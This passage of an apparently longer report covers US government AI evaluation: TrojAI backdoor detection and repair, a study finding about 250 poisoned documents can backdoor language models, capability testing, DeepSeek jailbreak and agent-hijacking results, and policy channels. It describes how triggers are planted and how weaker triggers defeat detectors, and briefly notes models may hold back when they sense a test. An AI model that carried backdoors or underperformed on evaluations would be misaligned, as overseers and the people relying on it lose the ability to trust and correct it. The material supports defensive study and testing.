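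IARPA assumed that a government buyer would receive a finished model without seeing how the supplier trained it. This is realistic for an agency that downloads an open-weight model, but less so for one that sends its claims to a model on the supplier's computers, because many TrojAI methods need access to the weights.

Four main teams of companies and universities competed. NIST led the evaluation, with help from Johns Hopkins University, Carnegie Mellon University and Sandia National Laboratories. Over the programme, the evaluators produced 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with backdoors. In each detection round, they published a training set of models, labelled to show which had backdoors, and kept a test set hidden. NIST ran the teams' software on machines with no network connection, so it could not send information about the hidden models back to its makers.

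Teams could still gradually tune their software to the hidden models, because they could submit a new version about every 12 hours and adjust it based on its score. In many rounds, NIST therefore kept a further "holdout" set to check whether software that scored well also worked on models it had not been tuned to. NIST also released fewer training models as the programme went on, and in some later rounds it gave teams only one clean model and one poisoned one.

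### Two ways to look for a backdoor

Most of the successful methods either analysed a model's weights or tried to reconstruct the trigger.

Weight analysis looks for traces of poisoning in a model's parameters. Software computes features of the weights, such as their average, spread and largest values, for many models already known to be clean or poisoned. A second, much smaller model then learns which patterns go with backdoors. For example, when a trigger makes a model give the same answer whatever the picture shows, the model has to link a huge variety of pictures to that answer, which can produce unusually large positive weights for it in the final layer.

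This approach is fast once the detector exists, and it does not involve running the suspect model. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a version that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger and works across several types of AI. However, someone has to collect or train many similar models, with and without backdoors, for the detector to learn from. The detector also gives only a probability, so an agency that rejected a supplier's model on this basis could not show the supplier what was wrong with it.

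Trigger reconstruction, which researchers usually call trigger inversion, works backwards from the model's behaviour to find a possible trigger. The software searches for a small change to ordinary inputs that pushes the model towards one particular wrong answer. For example, changing a few pixels should not make the model read every stop sign as a speed limit sign. If the software finds a small patch that does, the patch may be the trigger or something close to it, and an agency can show it to the supplier as evidence.

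The search can be very slow because the software may have to try every combination of right and wrong answers. In one object-detection round, NIST allowed 10 minutes per model, but existing tools needed about 50 hours. A team led by Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising searches early. Text is also difficult to search because software can't change a word in small steps, as it can a pixel's colour, and check whether each step helps. The Purdue team got round this by letting the software search over blends of words, then narrowing the blend down to likely trigger words.

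### How NIST scored the entries

For each hidden model, an entry had to give the probability that the model contained a backdoor. NIST at first ranked entries mainly by cross-entropy. The penalty for each model is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the entry gave to the correct answer. The score is the average penalty over all the models, so a lower score is better.

Suppose a detector assigns a clean model a 0.9 probability of being poisoned. It has assigned only 0.1 to the correct answer, so the penalty is −ln(0.1), or 2.3. With a probability of 0.999, the penalty would have been 6.9. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.69, so one overconfident mistake can outweigh the benefit of many correct answers.

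The teams responded by adjusting their probabilities. In one round, a team got the best cross-entropy score with a detector that output only two probabilities, 0 and 0.92. Another entry from the same team was better at telling poisoned models from clean ones but had a worse cross-entropy score. Well-calibrated probabilities are useful to a buyer, but IARPA mainly wanted to know whether the detectors could tell poisoned models from clean ones.

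The programme therefore switched to the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve shows how many poisoned models a detector catches, and how many clean ones it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging a model changes. The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

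A detector with a high AUC on TrojAI's models could still give an agency mostly false alarms, because about half of those models had backdoors and the share on the market is probably far lower. For example, a detector that catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would raise 5,000 alarms on 10,000 models if half were poisoned, and 4,500 of the alarms would be correct. If only 10 of the models were poisoned, just 9 of about 1,000 alarms would be correct. An agency would need a second, more careful check before accusing a supplier.

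### What the programme found

The teams did well on many kinds of model. These are the best scores that Reese and colleagues list for trigger reconstruction and related methods in five of the rounds:

| Task | Date of round | Hidden test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising traffic signs | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
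| Finding objects in pictures | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Spotting hackers' control signals in network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

Neither weight analysis nor trigger reconstruction was best in every round. A simple form of weight analysis scored 0.99 on an image-recognition round in 2022, where the best trigger-reconstruction score was 0.86. On the object-detection round in the table, no version of the same weight analysis scored above 0.56, which is close to guessing. Weight analysis generally performed worse as models became larger and more complex, and Reese and colleagues consider trigger reconstruction arguably the more successful approach overall. Combining detectors from different teams worked better on the test models than combining several from one team, but the gains did not always carry over to the holdout models.

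Moving a method from images to text, or from text to network traffic, took the teams a lot of work. Many detectors were also sensitive to details such as how long the evaluators had trained a model. A detector that scores 0.95 on one type of model may therefore do much worse on the model an agency wants to buy.

The teams also kept finding "triggers" that nobody had planted, which researchers call natural trojans. A model may learn that cows appear on grass, and then report a cow wherever there is enough grass. These accidental shortcuts caused many false alarms, because a detector cannot easily tell them from planted ones. The distinction may matter less to a buyer than it did in the contest, because an attacker who discovers a natural trojan can exploit it too, and it may cause mistakes even if nobody does. Some of the detection methods could therefore help developers find ordinary safety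 flaws.

Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. NIST scored repairs on fidelity, the product of two numbers: the fraction by which the repair reduces the trigger's success rate, and the share of its normal accuracy that the model keeps. If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model keeps 90% of its accuracy, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The best method for image models scored at least 0.94, but a high score does not prove that a model is free of backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved scientific problem.

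### What remained unsolved for language models

The perfect score for language models in the table is weak evidence that the problem is solved. The score came from 12 models, and language models of every kind made up only about 1% of the models NIST built for the programme. The backdoors in that round were also unusually easy to find. Each trigger was a fixed phrase that produced a fixed reply, and the models had practically memorised both. For example, after the word "mercury", one model would add "laboratory thermometer" because that was its trigger phrase.

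The Purdue-led team's detector relied on this memorisation. It tried each item in the model's vocabulary as the possible start of a planted reply and looked for sequences that the model continued with suspiciously high confidence. In the team's own larger experiment, on 125 language models, the method had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. This is much stronger evidence than a test on 12 models, but the planted replies were again fixed pieces of text. The detector would have no such sequence to find if a backdoor made a claims assistant slightly more generous to certain applicants, in different words each time.

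Even fixed phrases could be hard to detect when the backdoor was less reliable. In the contest, every trigger in a poisoned language model had to work more than 95% of the time. Carnegie Mellon researchers took the four detectors that had scored perfectly and tested them on models whose triggers worked less often. Results varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. In a similar experiment they ran on older question-answering models, the typical detector lost less than 0.05 of AUC. A weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker. A fraudster whose trigger works 30% of the time can put it in ten false claims and expect three to succeed.

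Repairing language models went even worse, with a best fidelity score of 0.52. A repair would get that score if it cut the success rate of an attacker's trigger from 100% to 48% without damaging the model.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models "represent a security crisis", referring to how poor the defences against backdoors are. A backdoor's trigger can be a phrase, an abstract idea or the direction a conversation has taken, and there are too many possible inputs for searching through them to be practical. The programme did not set out to measure how common backdoors are in the models that agencies buy, so the conclusion does not mean that they are common. The largest models in the programme had 9 billion parameters, and the teams did not test advanced reasoning models or agents, which can take harmful actions as well as give wrong answers.

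Part of the problem was that the programme moved more slowly than the technology it studied. IARPA designed it in 2019, when image classifiers were the obvious subject. Meta released the weights of its LLaMA language models in February 2023, which allowed TrojAI to start work on large language models, but the first round on them came in April 2024. By the time the final report came out in January 2026, developers had moved on to reasoning models and agents, which the teams had not tested. Some delay is unavoidable because it takes time to build thousands of test models and run fair rounds, but a funder can shorten it by reserving part of the budget for systems that do not exist when the programme starts.

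TrojAI left resources that others can use. NIST published models and ran a public leaderboard open to outside researchers, although fewer took part than the organisers had hoped. For official results, teams had to supply detectors that others could retrain on new models, which makes the detectors easier to transfer to an agency. Reese and colleagues say that IARPA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, are looking to continue the work in other programmes.

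They recommend that, besides using a detector, organisations check where data and models come from, filter inputs and outputs, watch for odd behaviour in use, and have a dedicated team or certification body test models before critical uses. For the benefits agency, some of these measures would limit the damage from a backdoor that no detector found. For instance, if a caseworker reviews a random sample of approvals, anyone who uses a trigger to get a false approval risks exposing the backdoor.

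### How little poisoned data an attacker needs

The danger from poisoned data depends partly on how much of it an attacker needs. Earlier research on language models usually expressed this amount as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, larger training sets would be harder to poison. For example, a model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. An attacker who needed 0.1% of them would have to plant 260 million tokens, or around 155,000 documents of about 1,700 tokens each.

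Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish when it met a trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers came mainly from UK AISI, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

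The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the output had visibly broken down, and the increase was over 200 by the end of training.

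The team found the same pattern in other settings. In one, they fine-tuned existing models (trained them further for a particular purpose), and the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. The models still behaved normally without the trigger and did about as well as before on standard tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

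If the pattern holds for larger models, their size will not protect them. A developer who collects more text from the internet gives attackers more places to plant documents, and the attackers still need only about the same number. The study also shows what research inside government can add, since few university groups could afford to train 72 language models from scratch, and a company working alone would have less reason to publish a weakness in its own kind of product.

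The result has important limits, most of which Souly and colleagues point out themselves:

- Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. A backdoor that made an agent take a specific harmful action in a specific situation might need many more examples.
- The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the pattern may not continue at much greater sizes.
- The researchers controlled the training data. A real attacker would have to get the documents into a developer's collection and past its filters.
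- Developers give a model further training after the first stage to make it helpful and safe. The team did not test whether the backdoors would survive this, and in one experiment extra training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

Evidence from other studies on the last point is mixed. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data for several models, and three of the four types of attack still had a measurable effect after later training. Those models had no more than 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones had been trained on less text than developers would normally use. In another 2024 study, backdoors survived standard safety training and were most persistent in the largest models, but the researchers had not planted them during initial training. None of these studies demonstrated a complete attack, from planting a few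 hundred documents on the public internet to controlling a finished commercial model.

Defenders have one advantage because the attacker has to act first. Once the poisoned documents are in place, a developer can search its training data for them and test the finished model. The benefits agency can do little of this if it buys access to a closed model. It would have to rely on the supplier's checks or negotiate a contract that lets government testers see the evidence.

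## How government testers look for new risks

The teams in TrojAI knew what they were looking for because the evaluators had planted it. Government testers who receive a new commercial model have to decide which harms to worry about, then find out whether the model makes any of them more likely. For example, they might fear that the model could help a criminal with little training break into the benefits agency's computers and steal claimants' records.

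### Turning a fear into a test

A claim such as "the model might help hackers" is too vague to test. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends that testers specify the harmful outcome, the level at which it becomes a concern, who would cause it, what tools that person already has, and which obstacle the model would remove. They can then measure how much the model changes speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. For example, they might ask whether the model lets someone who already has ordinary hacking software get into a typical agency's network in a day instead of several months. If free software already makes this possible in a day, the model adds little risk.

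Testers cannot attack a real agency, so they write tasks that stand in for real attacks. Many cyber tests use "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must exploit a flaw in a program to read hidden text. CAISI built a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, from 285 difficult challenges on a platform that Arizona State University developed. These challenges are easy to score, but each contains a flaw that someone put there for the solver to find. A real network may have no such flaw and may have staff who notice intruders.

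Testers who choose their tasks after seeing the results can make a model look strong or weak. CAISSI, then called CAISI, committed to a set of benchmarks in advance for NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek had reported results that put its model level with American models about two months old. CAISSI found that it performed more like an American model released eight months earlier. The two results differed mainly because they came from different benchmarks. CAISSI's included a private one it had written, so the answers were unlikely to be in the model's training data.

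### Drawing out the model's full ability

A criminal may give a model good tools and let it try many times, so a test that does neither can underestimate the danger. Researchers call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation". CAISSI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with the developer's recommended settings and the maximum amount of reasoning, inside a program that let it act as an agent. On the cyber challenges, the model had a budget of 1 million tokens, counted by a weighted formula. CAISSI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science benchmark to check that it had set the model up properly, because a badly configured model can look safer than it is.

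People can also fail to get the best from a model. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without access to language models on computer-based biology tasks that could serve good or harmful ends, allowing up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% range 2.63 to 6.87), but models working alone often did better than novices using them. Tests of novices may therefore understate what people could do after learning to use a model well.

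Elicitation has no clear stopping point. If a model still fails a task after weeks of testing, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right instructions. It may also hold back because it detects signs of a test. Success on a dangerous task is therefore stronger evidence of danger than failure is of safety.

### Scores and their uncertainty

Suppose the model solves 60 of 100 cyber tasks, a success rate *p* of 0.6. If the tasks are like a random sample from a much larger pool, the standard error of that rate is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of tasks. The standard error measures how much the rate typically varies from one random sample to another. Here it is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 0.05. A 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side, so the model's success rate on the whole pool is plausibly between 50% and 70%. Another model that solved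 50 of the 100 tasks could be just as capable. Halving the width of the range would take 400 tasks, and good tasks take experts a long time to write.

The formula assumes that tasks are independent. If the 100 tasks were 20 flaws in five similar versions each, a model that could exploit a flaw would probably solve all five versions. The range would then be closer to 40% to 80%. NIST has published work on statistical models that can account for groups of similar tasks. According to ExecutiveGov, these models can measure uncertainty more precisely than simple averages if analysts specify them correctly.

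The formula is also unreliable when a model solves none of the tasks, because it gives a standard error of zero. A model that succeeds 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing every task in a 100-task test. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts with that model would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Testers also need something to compare a score with. Uplift tests compare people who have the model with people who don't, as in the biology study. For four benchmarks, that study also had results from experts with internet access but no language model, and novices with language models outscored those experts on three.

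CAISSI compares models using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability *θ* and each task as a question with a difficulty *δ*. The probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(*θ*−*δ*)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISSI then converts the abilities to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task.

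On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. These overall scores don't show how much the gap between models can vary by subject. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on one set of competition mathematics problems, 97% to 92%, but scored lower, 44% to 60%, on converting software from one programming language to another.

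In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the same theory to examine what new models could do that older ones could not. They found that many tasks no longer provided useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risks. The average score across all tasks could therefore change little while scores on these difficult tasks rose quickly.

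The last step is to report enough detail for someone else to judge the result. For example, CAISI disclosed that it had estimated V4 Pro's cyber score from only some of the challenges. It also warned that its scores on a popular software engineering benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, tools and token budgets. Consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible are "only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

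### Who tests for which danger

In the United States, CAISI leads the unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Nuclear weapons are not on its list of priorities. Testers may need classified information even to tell whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is correct, and the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories have that information. NIST says CAISI coordinates with the Energy Department on evaluations and how to conduct them.

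The National Security Agency (NSA) has the main role in classified cyber testing. A senior official there wants access to "all" AI models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part in the government's voluntary programme.

The UK AISI combines testing with a larger research role. CAISI's remit is more focused on national competition, since the agency must also compare American systems with those of adversaries and assess how widely people are adopting foreign ones.

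### The June 2026 order

President Trump gave the NSA its new role in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order he signed on 2 June 2026. Officials from the Treasury, the NSA and the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials.

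Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together. Their early access is meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. For example, a power company might use the model to find and fix flaws in its systems before criminals could use it to exploit them.

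A developer may offer less than the maximum of thirty days, or no time at all. The order prohibits using this section to create any mandatory licence or approval, but developers may still feel pressure to cooperate. In June, the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market. It then worked with the company on security before they became available again (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

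The White House completed the voluntary framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. According to people briefed on a draft, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either condition. The government would store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. This makes the results more relevant to the finished product but leaves less time to fix problems.

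The framework excludes open-weight models, which is a significant gap because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. CAISI tests some open-weight models from China, but only after their release.

### CAISSI's tests of DeepSeek

In one such evaluation, published on 30 September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model outperformed the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

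The security results are more useful to an agency choosing a model. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. An agency cannot tell from that ratio alone how often such attacks succeed, because it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

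Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". But CAISI called the results preliminary and did not endorse any model, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags*.

One finding about cost was out of date within about seven months. In September 2025, an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which came out on 1 May 2026, CAISI found the new model cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. The evaluation covered capability and cost but not resistance to jailbreaking or hijacking, so the 2025 security figures may be too high or too low for V4 Pro.

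### Tests with unreleased data

NIST launched a different kind of programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Organisations can supply a private dataset and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the models on the data without releasing it, so developers cannot train on it. The programme measures useful skills rather than dangerous ones. It began with three tasks and one example model, whose scores appear in NIST's *AITE Test Results*. Lower scores are better on all three tasks.

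| Task | Trials | Measure | Score (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from an image whether a tiny semiconductor device contains one quantum dot, two or none | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Judge from an image and text whether a set of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | Average of two error rates | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Judge from three video frames whether a public safety event is happening | 3,000 | Weighted cost of errors | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

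The genetics score is worse than guessing. The average error rate weights wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected variants equally, so a coin toss would score about 0.5. A large test can thus show precisely that a model is useless for a task. The public safety score is much less certain despite its 3,000 trials, with the top of its range more than three times the bottom.

The benefits agency could weight some errors more heavily than others, as the public safety test does. It might count a wrong refusal as five times as bad as a wrong approval if refusals leave people without money for food. Two assistants with the same 4% error rate could then have very different scores.

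AITE includes only one model so far, so it cannot yet compare products. NIST (2026) plans to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas. The pace will depend on capacity and on how many organisations take part. NIST also intends to publish a leaderboard that names each model and gives the uncertainty of its scores.

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, also relies on unreleased questions. The company Scale AI developed it under a research agreement with CAISSI and announced it in October 2026. It has 600 realistic questions whose answers could help someone make either a useful substance or a dangerous one, whereas earlier chemistry benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

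Scale tested about 30 leading models. They were generally right about 50% of the time, and the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). With 600 independent questions, the 95% range around the best score would be roughly 63% to 71%. The models' judgements of how serious a question was often differed from the experts'. The models usually answered questions even when they recognised a possible harmful use.

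Models are sometimes right to answer, because many chemists ask such questions for good reasons. But models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, which is more worrying. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the researchers had expected them to. The scores do not measure how much a novice could achieve with a model's help. Someone without a laboratory may be unable to use a correct answer, though an expert may save weeks even with one that is partly wrong.

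### Classified and public testing

Government testers need to keep some of their work secret. If test questions leak into training data, a model can score well by remembering the answers. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, gave this as a reason for governments to have their own tests. Publishing results can also be dangerous, since a full record of how a model broke into a common type of server would show anyone else with access to that model how to do the same. Even publishing the threshold for a covered frontier model might help a developer avoid review by staying just below it.

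These reasons justify hiding the cyber tasks, and perhaps the scores. They are much weaker reasons to hide the voluntary framework, which is not classified, according to The Next Web. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then federal agencies faced a lawsuit, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026).

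Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Anyone can read how CAISI tested V4 Pro and question the choice of benchmarks or token budgets, even though some of the tasks are private. Outsiders can't check the NSA's process this way. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that the public won't be able to comment on the criteria.

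The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. They have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. But the centres it names already work under contract to the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. A second team with security clearance could still catch technical mistakes without making secrets public.

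Openness saves work for other agencies as well. M-25-21 directs civilian agencies to reuse one another's assessments of AI, but a benefits agency cannot reuse a classified result its staff are not allowed to read. CAISI is working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. If the methods work, an agency might be able to test a supplier's model on sensitive records without giving the supplier those records.

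### Why a danger test does not show that a model suits a job

A model could pass all the government's tests for dangerous capabilities and still be a poor choice for assessing benefit claims. A low score on a hacking test may reassure the NSA, but the test doesn't measure whether the model can apply the rules on disability payments. A model that scores high on it might still assess claims very well.

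Tests for dangerous capabilities also count success differently from tests of everyday reliability. If a model produces a working break-in once in ten attempts, testers should treat it as capable, because an attacker can keep trying. A claims assistant that gave the right recommendation that rarely would be too unreliable to use. Testers looking for danger use expert instructions and good tools to find the most a model can do, but the agency needs to know what the model usually does when a busy caseworker gives it a blurred scan.

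Results on jailbreaking and hijacking carry over better, because fraudsters may attack the claims assistant in similar ways. The agency would still have to repeat the tests on its own version, with its own documents and filters. NIST's *FAQs* on AITE describe data "reflective of the actual data and application" as essential, and warn against expecting a model's scores to carry over to new tasks.

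The benefits agency could offer NIST a set of old claims with agreed outcomes and learn how several models performed on them without running the tests itself. But AITE is accepting only a few new tests in its first phase, and it chooses them partly by how easy they are to add. An agency that needs an assistant next year would probably have to do its own testing.

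## How findings change policy

If the benefits agency's staff discover that hidden text can steer the claims assistant, they can fix their own system that week, but protecting other agencies takes longer. Someone has to report the problem to an office outside the agency, and that office has to take responsibility for it. Officials then draft a rule and get other departments to approve it. The rule has to bind the agencies that use such assistants, and someone has to check that they follow it.

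It can be hard to get an office to take responsibility for a finding. Hidden text in a claim, for example, is a cybersecurity problem, a fault in an AI model and a way to commit fraud, so each office that could act may assume that another will.

### Six months from an order to a working rule

A week after NSPM-11, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which assigns most of these steps for the cybersecurity of national security systems. It authorizes the Committee on National Security Systems to issue directives that agencies must follow if they own or operate such systems. The committee's members are the director of the NSA and the chief information officers of the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the federal government. The Office of Management and Budget, with help from the NSA, checks that civilian agencies comply.

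Changing policy can take months, even when the president orders it. Under the timetable for new rules on reporting security incidents, the NSA's director had 60 days to recommend reporting standards, including thresholds for which incidents count. The committee then has up to 60 days to add them to its policies, and agencies have another 60 to change their own procedures. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the new rules will reach the staff who handle incidents on 9 December 2026, 180 days after the president signed the memorandum.

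### Fast and slow channels

Governments have several ways to turn a finding into a change of practice, and they vary widely in speed and force.

| Channel | Speed | Whom it binds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Usually yearly or slower | The agency or agencies the guidance covers | Officials can complete a review without changing anything |
| Technical standard | Months to reach an outline, and longer to finish | Nobody, unless a law, order or contract requires it | The technology may change before the standard is ready |
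| Contract clause | Quick in a new contract, slower in an existing one | One supplier | The supplier may refuse, or charge more |
| Binding cyber directive | Potentially immediate | Every agency that receives it | It deals with security threats, not ordinary mistakes |
| Incident report | Hours to months | Nobody, until someone acts on it | The organisation at fault may report late or not at all |
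| Audit | After the event | Depends on who can act on the results | The auditor may lack access or independence |

Binding directives are the fastest way for findings to change policy. Under NSPM-12, the NSA's director can order an agency to take any lawful action to protect a national security system from a threat that officials know of or reasonably suspect. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Homeland Security Department, has similar powers over civilian systems. The executive order of 2 June 2026 directed CISA to issue binding directives that prioritise cyber defence, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026).

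CISA could therefore order every civilian agency to strip hidden text from uploads. It would have a much weaker basis for an order if the claims assistant made far more mistakes with people who write in a second language, because nobody is attacking the system. Agencies would have to handle that finding under M-25-21, which relies on each agency to monitor its own AI. So agencies have an emergency procedure for security flaws and a much slower one for safety and fairness problems, although a claimant who wrongly loses a benefit suffers the same harm whichever kind of problem caused it.

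Contract clauses are more flexible. A Pentagon instruction on software, which took effect on 8 September, calls for contractual guarantees that suppliers will not train outside models on the department's data or prompts. It also requires software teams to record which models and versions they used (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). If researchers later found a backdoor in one version, the Pentagon could use those records to trace the software that version had helped write.

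Ending a contract can also cut testers off from a supplier's models. NSPM-11 directs agencies to drop companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but the White House allows agency heads to grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include testing and evaluation. Government testers could therefore keep studying a model that other officials had stopped buying.

### What a year's delay costs

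A yearly review may have been frequent enough for slower technologies. If an AI capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) between annual reviews. With a doubling time of four months, that is 2³, or eightfold.

| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 23 times |
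| 6 months | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.8 times |

For example, the capability might be the length of task that an AI agent can complete without help. With a four-month doubling time, an agent limited to half-hour tasks at one review could manage four-hour tasks by the next. If an agency had let its agents work unsupervised because they could do little in half an hour, its main reason for the rule would have stopped being true well before the next review.

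The 18-month column is often more realistic. If officials need six months to draft and clear a rule, and the rule stays in force for a year, the evidence behind it is 18 months old by the end of that year. Faster drafting would help as much as more frequent reviews.

The formula works only for capabilities that someone has measured, and different skills can improve at very different rates. An eightfold gain in capability doesn't mean eight times as much harm. Some rules, such as stripping hidden text from letters, remain worthwhile however capable the model is. Rules that depend on what AI cannot do go out of date much faster and most need review between the scheduled dates.

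### Agent security and the slow work of standards

NIST's work on AI agents is an example of the standards channel. On 14 August 2025, NIST published a concept paper on adapting its long-established catalogue of security controls to AI. Each adaptation, which NIST called an "overlay", is a selection of controls adjusted for one kind of system. The first five were to cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the practices of AI developers, according to Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025).

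More specific evidence that agents needed such controls soon followed. On 30 September 2025, CAISI reported that attackers could hijack agents built on a DeepSeek model far more easily than agents built on American models. On 8 January 2026, CAISI (2026) asked the public for information on how to measure and improve the security of agents. The agency named hijacking and backdoor attacks as threats in its notice, and warned that they could affect public safety and undermine consumer confidence.

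The same office studied the problem and then asked how to fix it, which removed one of the usual handovers from research to policy. But the notice came out of years of research by many groups, and the DeepSeek tests were only one part of that.

Progress after that was slow. In January NIST was also seeking comments on an annotated outline of one overlay, with a deadline of 13 February, according to a copy of its project page on Longterm Wiki. The overlay was for predictive AI, a much older technology than agents. An outline comes before the first public draft and the final version, so this overlay was still at an early stage six months after the concept paper.

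NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* encourages industry to lead the development of standards. NIST hosts technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards, so that people will adopt agents widely and with confidence. Companies know their own agents best, so they may well write more practical standards than officials would. But they also have an interest in standards that their products already meet, and no company has to adopt the resulting standards.

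Civilian agencies already have to choose security controls from NIST's catalogue, and NSPM-12 makes relevant NIST standards the minimum for national security systems unless the committee decides otherwise. A NIST overlay for AI agents could therefore affect agencies soon after publication. Most of the delay comes before then, while NIST and its commenters work out what the controls should be.

### Mythos and the June executive order

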